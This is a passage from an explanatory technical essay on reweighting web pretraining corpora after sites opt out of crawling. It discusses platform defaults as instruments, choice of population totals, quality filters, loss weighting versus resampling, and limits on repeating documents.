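This assumes that no owner would refuse training under the first default but allow it under the second. The developer learns that weighting up the remaining shops on the second platform would overrepresent long product descriptions.

Lawenda suggests that changes to a platform's default settings, such as Shoptet's in late summer 2026, could serve as natural experiments. But real platforms may not have similar customers, since Shoptet's shops are mostly Czech and Slovak, while IdoSell's are Polish.

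Comparing shops within Shoptet avoids this problem, but owners' choices may still affect which text is available. Some shops refuse training, about 1% allow all uses, and the rest have no signal. If the shops with no signal lack it because their owners changed the setting, the missing text depends partly on those owners' choices. A developer could instead compare the text that Common Crawl copied in August 2026, before the change, from shops that now refuse training and shops that do not. If the text from the two groups is similar, it would be more plausible that Shoptet's missing text is missing at random.

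Even this comparison is impossible with some defaults. PixelX, a German hosting provider, serves a default robots.txt file that refuses crawlers for every site without its own. Lawenda could recognise PixelX's customers only by this default file, so he could not identify those who had replaced it, and he left PixelX out of his models.

Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new sites whether to block AI crawlers, but their answers cannot serve as an instrument because the owners choose them. Its switch to default blocking in September 2026 is more promising because a developer could compare sites that joined just before the switch with those that joined just after, as long as owners did not time their arrival to avoid the new default.

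A developer can learn a good deal about small shops from platform defaults, but almost nothing about newspapers that write their own robots.txt files. As with any instrument, a default provides little information about sites that would refuse under either setting. In the Slovak registry sample, files written for a single site account for 47% of opt-outs, more than platform defaults do.

### What the totals should describe

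Besides information about each site, the developer needs a population for the weights to match. Visokay and colleagues use Common Crawl as a sampling frame because its index lists every page in a snapshot. From each snapshot, they drew 20,000 sites in six tiers of PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. They then drew random pages from each site, which gives every page a known chance of selection:

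chance = (sites drawn / sites in the tier) × (pages drawn / pages on the site)

If researchers draw 5,000 of the 1 million sites in a tier, and 10 of the 50 pages on one of those sites, each page on that site has a 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.001, chance of selection. Each of the ten sampled pages then represents 1,000 pages in the crawl. These chances cover only sampling from the crawl, not the earlier step at which sites refuse the crawler.

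A developer could count every page in the frame equally or give more weight to pages that people are likely to see. Visokay and colleagues call this likelihood exposure, and measure it by the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. The last column below shows the weight that would turn one set of proportions into the other.

| Sites, ranked by PageRank | Share of pages | Share of exposure | Weight |
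|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% | 7.19 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 1.98 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 1.19 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 0.79 |
| 1% to 10% | 28.3% | 15.4% | 0.54 |
| Remaining 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% | 0.56 |

Under exposure weighting, a page on a top site counts about 13 times as much as one in the lowest tier. The corpus would also contain less AI-generated text, because in August 2026 such text appeared on 11.6% of top-tier pages and 27.5% of lowest-tier pages.

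Exposure in this sense is a rough guide to readership. The top tier includes WordPress.org, Wix and Mozilla, which may owe some of their links to the software they supply. Visits would be a better measure, and the million most visited sites account for 95% of page loads in Google Chrome. But the public data give each site's rank only as a broad band, such as the top 1,000 or the top 10,000.

Using the wrong population can cause large errors. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, measured security problems on 500,000 sites from Tranco and 24.8 million hosts from Common Crawl. Estimates from random Tranco samples differed from the Common Crawl figure by up to 19.6 percentage points, and larger samples did not remove the difference. A developer who took population totals from a popularity list such as Tranco would probably misjudge the rest of the web in the same way.

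A developer who wants to improve political balance might prefer totals that describe people's views, because web text did not represent the public even before sites withdrew. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the sites in OpenWebText, a corpus of pages that were popular on Reddit, supply 75% of its documents. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, and 43% identified as liberal compared with 19% as conservative.

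Matching the corpus to public opinion would require totals from surveys and a reliable label for the views in every document. It would also give more weight to common factual mistakes.

If the goal is only to correct for sites' withdrawal, the best target is the corpus the developer would have collected if no site had refused. The closest available guide to that corpus is probably an older snapshot, updated for new sites and new kinds of text. Readership and public opinion are also defensible targets, but using either means redesigning the corpus, which requires a separate argument for the new proportions.

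### Quality filters as a second selection

The corpus a developer would have collected also depends on the quality filter. If a share p of a group's text stays available and the filter keeps a share f of that, the chance that any piece of the group's text reaches the corpus is p × f. A developer might hope the filter will remove the extra misinformation that withdrawal leaves behind.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random web pages by their vocabulary, then used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets with high factual ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones.

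The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With this many articles, that p-value corresponds to a maximum gap of about two percentage points between the distributions, so the filter would keep almost the same share of both groups at any cutoff. In the earlier news example, an equal f for both groups leaves misinformation sites at 26.1% of the total.

The filter's scores did vary with topic, length and the authors' backgrounds. Among opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher.

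More recent filters can also miss a loss of reliable news. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores text from 0 to 5 for educational quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's tokens scoring at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward. Over roughly the same period, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell by about two fifths. These outlets supply too little of FineWeb to affect the average much, so a developer who monitored only the educational score would not notice the decline.

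Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters to the sites in their collection and found that some of the quality classifiers act like topic filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols can also favour some topics. The rules DeepMind developed for its Gopher model removed 47% of the pages in a fashion category and 40% in one for online stores, but only 19% of legal pages.

Shops are also the sites that Shoptet's default withdraws. If these rules affect Czech shops as they do English-language ones, much of the withdrawn text would never have reached the corpus, and weights based on unfiltered sites would overcorrect. A developer can avoid this by running the filter on an older snapshot and estimating the propensities only from the pages that pass. This works only for sites that the older crawl reached because, as Paris and colleagues point out, a filter cannot recover a page that the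 crawler never fetched.

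## What weights do to a neural network

Even if a developer knew the right weight for every remaining site, the effect of those weights on a neural network would depend on how the developer applies them, how often the network trains on each document and how long training lasts.

### Multiplying the loss or repeating the document

Multiplying a document's loss has the same average effect on the model's updates as showing the document more often. Each update uses the gradient, which measures how the loss on a small batch of documents responds to each parameter. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that multiplying the loss makes the gradient vary at least as much from batch to batch as showing the document more often does, and usually more.

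An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, work out the difference for two groups. Let a₁ and a₂ be the groups' shares of the population, f₁ and f₂ their shares of the remaining data, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients. The average squared gradient is then

sampling: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂²

loss weighting: (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂²

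The average gradient is the same in both cases, so any difference between these two lines is noise. In the earlier news example, reputable outlets make up 86.6% of the original sites and 73.9% of the remaining ones. If gradients are equally large in both groups, loss weighting raises the average squared gradient by about 8%, which matches the loss in Kish's effective sample size.

The noise matters more when a large group is nearly missing from the data. An and colleagues simulated a group that makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the data. The same calculation gives an increase of 280% for this group. Training that started near the best solution stayed near it with resampling, but soon jumped to a worse one with loss weights.

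Li, Xu and colleagues found the same difference in a translation model trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The gradient's size had a variance of 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with resampling. The model learned Romanian faster with resampling, although both methods reached the same loss after enough training. When the researchers replaced Czech with French, heavy resampling made the model overfit the Romanian sentences before it had finished learning French.

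Developers who weight by language or domain often apply the weights through sampling. *XDoGE* (2025), a method for multilingual training, leaves the loss unchanged and draws the same text several times when a language has a high weight but little data.

The two methods also repeat documents a different number of times. Suppose each news site holds the same amount of text, and the developer wants to train on as many tokens as the full set of 3,672 sites would have supplied. With sampling, the model trains on the remaining reputable outlets 2.5 times and the misinformation sites 1.1 times. With loss weighting, it trains on everything 2.14 times, with rescaled weights of 1.17 for the reputable outlets and 0.52 for the misinformation sites. Loss weighting therefore repeats the scarce reputable text slightly less but uses more computation on misinformation.

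### Classifiers that outgrow their weights

The best-known warning about weighting a neural network's training examples comes from Byrd and Lipton (2019), *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, and recorded the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs.

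Early in training, the weights changed this share a lot. After 1,000 passes over the photographs, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the weights and the share. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The effect fades because the network learns to label every training image correctly. It then no longer has to sacrifice accuracy on cats to improve on dogs, and it can keep lowering the loss by giving all the correct labels higher probabilities. For an image that the network already classifies with confidence, the loss is close to e^(−m), where the margin m measures how far the network's score favours the correct label. Multiplying by a weight w gives

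w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed reduction matters less and less.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that if a straight boundary can separate two classes, training a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. The weights affect only the speed of convergence. But convergence is very slow, because the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the weights may still have a large effect if a developer stops early. Xu, Ye and Ruan also show that weights do not change the margin a neural network eventually reaches, provided the network separates the training data and is trained with almost no penalty on large parameters.

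Byrd and Lipton found that stronger L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A drawback of relying on the penalty is that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons.

In an experiment that closely resembles withdrawal, they deleted many of the images of one class, then reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. The deletion made the network favour the intact class, and the weights did not restore the balance.

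The same fading occurred when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. However, with the more extreme weights, the model's predictions took over 100 passes to settle, while developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four.

### Several correct continuations

A photograph in Byrd and Lipton's experiment shows either a cat or a dog, but a sentence can continue in more than one way. Suppose two remaining articles contain the words "The new tax will". The reputable outlet's article continues with "raise" and has a weight of 2.50, while the misinformation site's article continues with "destroy" and has a weight of 1.10. If the model gives "raise" a probability q and "destroy" the rest, the weighted loss is

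−2.50 × ln q − 1.10 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when 2.50/q equals 1.10/(1 − q), or

q = 2.50 / (2.50 + 1.10) = 0.69

With equal weights, the best q would be 0.50. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.69 lowers the weighted loss from 2.50 to 2.22, but raising it further to 0.90 increases the loss to 2.80. The model can't give both words a probability near one, so the weights determine the best prediction no matter how long training continues. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove the equivalent result for linear classifiers when no boundary separates the classes.

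This protection depends on the model seeing the same context in both articles. But a language model also reads the headline and everything else before the phrase, so the two contexts usually differ. A large model that reads both articles many times can memorise that one continues with "raise" and the other with "destroy". Its loss on both then approaches zero, and the weights stop mattering, as they did for the photographs.

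Byrd and Lipton tested a similar situation by giving 5% of the training images the wrong label. No general rule could then separate the classes, but the network memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights still had little effect. Ambiguous text therefore keeps the weights effective only until the model memorises it.

In a single pass, the model predicts each document before training on it, so it cannot have memorised the text unless the corpus contains copies. That makes ordinary pretraining more like the early stage of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, when the weights still had an effect. Each further pass makes memorisation easier, and a developer who weights by sampling repeats the documents with the largest weights most often.

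### Loss weights in language models

Recent experiments confirm that loss weights can have a large effect in pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge text for each token of mathematics. After an initial period of equal weighting, they changed only the loss weights.

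Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the MMLU score. The researchers tested ratios up to 7 to 1, which covers most of the weights in the news examples but not the largest weights that correcting for nonresponse can require.

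They also developed a rule that makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, the rule raised the GSM8K score from 29.7% to 46.8% and improved scores on all four other benchmarks. The effect therefore lasted through the longer run, though most of these comparisons used one training run per setting.

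Like the performance weights discussed earlier, these weights are meant to improve the model, not to make the corpus representative. Li, Zhang and colleagues' rule favours domains with low losses, whereas an earlier method described by Liang and colleagues favours individual examples with high losses. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their weights change the biases a model learns. Their results make it plausible that a correct set of survey weights would affect a language model, but they don't show that a weight of 2.50 would shift its output by the intended amount.

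One reason for doubt is the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. With the simplest optimizer, doubling the weight on a document's loss doubles the document's contribution to an update. This relationship is only approximate for most language models, because developers usually train them with optimizers such as Adam or Muon, which rescale the gradients first.

### How often a model can reread a document

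If a model would have trained on the full corpus once, sampling by inverse propensity means it trains on the remaining text of a group with propensity p an average of 1/p times. A group that has lost three quarters of its text has a propensity of 0.25, so the model trains on what remains four times on average.

Four is also roughly the limit that Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. When they trained that model four times on 44 billion tokens, its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion tokens. From all their runs, they estimated how many passes over fresh text a given number of repeated passes is worth:

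value = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/15))

The table applies this formula to some of the groups discussed earlier, treating every site that blocks crawlers as fully withdrawn.

| Group | Share that remains | Passes needed | Value in fresh passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited sites, for OpenAI | 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Reputable news outlets | 40% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| A group at the threshold | 25% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
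| Shops on the Polish platform IdoSell | 4.8% | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| Slovak sites with Cloudflare's managed file | 2.1% | 47.0 | 15.3 |

The reputable outlets are well within the limit. The last two groups would get only 58% and 33% of their intended weight. The formula never gives a value above 16, however many times the model trains on the text, and no number of passes corresponds to a propensity of zero.

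The threshold of 0.25 assumes a single planned pass. If the developer planned two passes over the full corpus, a group with a propensity of 0.5 would need four. The threshold comes from experiments in which Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the entire corpus, whereas nonresponse weighting repeats some groups much more than others.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied that case in over 2,000 training runs. They mixed a small amount of text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with plentiful English text that the model saw only once. Loss on new German text was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over the German training data, because the fresh English text delayed overfitting. If a developer can repeat a small group 20 times, the threshold falls to 0.05.

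Muennighoff and colleagues' limit is the point where repeated text stops being almost as good as fresh text, while Sedova and colleagues' limit is the point where it stops helping at all. Repeating a group up to the second limit still improves the model, but the later passes contribute much less than fresh documents would. The first limit is more relevant to nonresponse weighting because a repeated document is supposed to stand in for a missing one.

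In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated text with fresh text and found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes when the model trains on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. These runs used models with at most 361 million parameters and no weight decay, a penalty similar to L2 regularization that makes repetition less harmful.

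The same amount of repetition did more damage when it fell on fewer documents. In one run, half the training tokens came from text that was used twice. In another, a third came from text that was used four times. Both runs had the same number of distinct tokens, but the second had a slightly higher loss. Very unequal weights therefore raise the loss slightly, beyond the effect of having fewer distinct tokens. Repeating the same documents several times in a row was much worse than spreading the repeats over training.

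Other results suggest that no single limit suits every corpus. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues found that the best number of passes was about five for mathematics and lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. The best number rose slightly in larger models if the total amount of training text grew with them. Chai and Xiong likewise found that code tolerates fewer repeats than ordinary web text. The limit on reusing a withdrawn news site's closest substitutes could therefore be higher or lower than the rule of four suggests, but nobody appears to have measured it for news.

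### How repetition limits change the mixture

The limit of four passes in *Olmix* leads to the same threshold. If a domain originally supplied a share P of the corpus and a fraction π of its text remains, four passes over that text can fill at most 4πP of a training run the same length as the original corpus. The domain can keep its original share only if π is at least 0.25.

If the domain falls below the threshold, other domains must make up the missing share. Chen, Murray and colleagues recalculated their best mixture with limits of two to five passes, and with no limit. As they relaxed the limit, the shares of the most useful topics, such as software development, rose steadily, while literature's share fell. Under the stricter limits, literature had partly made up for a shortage of more useful text. In a corpus reduced by withdrawal, a strict limit would similarly give some of the news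 domain's share to topics that are more plentiful but are not a substitute for news.

Of the ways tested to impose the limit, the best was to let the small proxy models train on any mixture and apply the limit only when choosing the final one. The final models then encoded correct answers at 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.786 when the limit also applied to the proxy mixtures. Applying it only to the proxy mixtures failed, because the chosen mixture still repeated one domain five times.

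### Trimming the largest weights

Capping the largest weights, which survey agencies call trimming, reduces variance but adds bias, because the capped groups no longer count in full.

Suppose a population has 900 ordinary sites and 100 investigative ones. After some withdraw, 810 ordinary sites and five investigative sites remain, with weights of 1.11 and 20. A trait occurs on 10% of the ordinary sites and 60% of the investigative ones, or 15% of the whole population. The table shows how different caps on the weights affect the estimate of that overall share if the sites within each group withdraw at random. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

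| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 15.0% | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 13.8% | −1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 11.1% | −3.9 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| No weights | 10.3% | −4.7 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

Capping the weights at 15 slightly improves the estimate, but capping them at 4 removes most of the correction. The best cap also depends on the size of the population. With a thousand times as many sites in each group, the standard errors would be about 32 times smaller and the biases would stay the same, so capping would only make the estimate worse.

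For most web corpora, the better reasons to trim weights are that later repeats add less to training and that large loss weights make the gradients noisier. A developer who caps passes at four for the first reason accepts the bias shown in the third row, even with millions of sites.

Part of the excess weight could go into the loss instead. For example, a weight of 20 could mean four passes with the loss multiplied by five. This has the noise problem described earlier, though, and the experiments with loss weights did not combine them with heavy repetition.

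The developer could also share the investigative sites' excess weight with similar sites, such as newspapers with a few reporters of their own, whose articles are closer to investigative reporting than a shop's product pages are. Sedova and colleagues tested something comparable with text sorted by a quality filter, and found that slightly less suitable text worked better than more repeats of the best text. Training repeatedly on a small set from the top 1% gave a loss of 2.80 on the kind of text they wanted, while training on a larger set from the rest of the top 10% gave 2.33.

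### Rephrasing as imputation

Instead of repeating a document, a developer can have a language model rephrase it, an alternative that Sedova and colleagues mention for web text. Rephrasing resembles imputation, the survey practice of filling in missing answers with plausible values. Both restore the dataset's original size without revealing what the missing people or sites would have contributed.

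Rephrasing can still add useful variety, because a model that sees a fact in several wordings has less opportunity to memorise any one of them. Chai and Xiong tested a much weaker form of variety, keeping the text the same but randomly changing how they split it into tokens. This slightly increased the loss after up to four passes, but after 16 passes it reduced the loss by 0.154 bits per byte, which removed most of the damage from heavy repetition. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of repeated text from the model, on top of strong weight decay, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

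Neither technique adds new facts, nor does faithful rephrasing. If only one newspaper reported a council vote and that paper has withdrawn from the corpus, rewriting the remaining articles will not reveal the result. If the remaining outlets mostly rewrite agency copy, rephrasing their articles will only produce more versions of the same copy.

The exception is a rewriting model that has learned information missing from the remaining text. If it was trained on the newspaper before the opt-out, it may add the result of the vote. The new corpus would then contain real information about the missing text, but the developer would have obtained it from the withdrawn articles through the model. A model trained only on permitted text avoids this problem, but it can add only what it learned from other permitted sources, along with its own errors and style.
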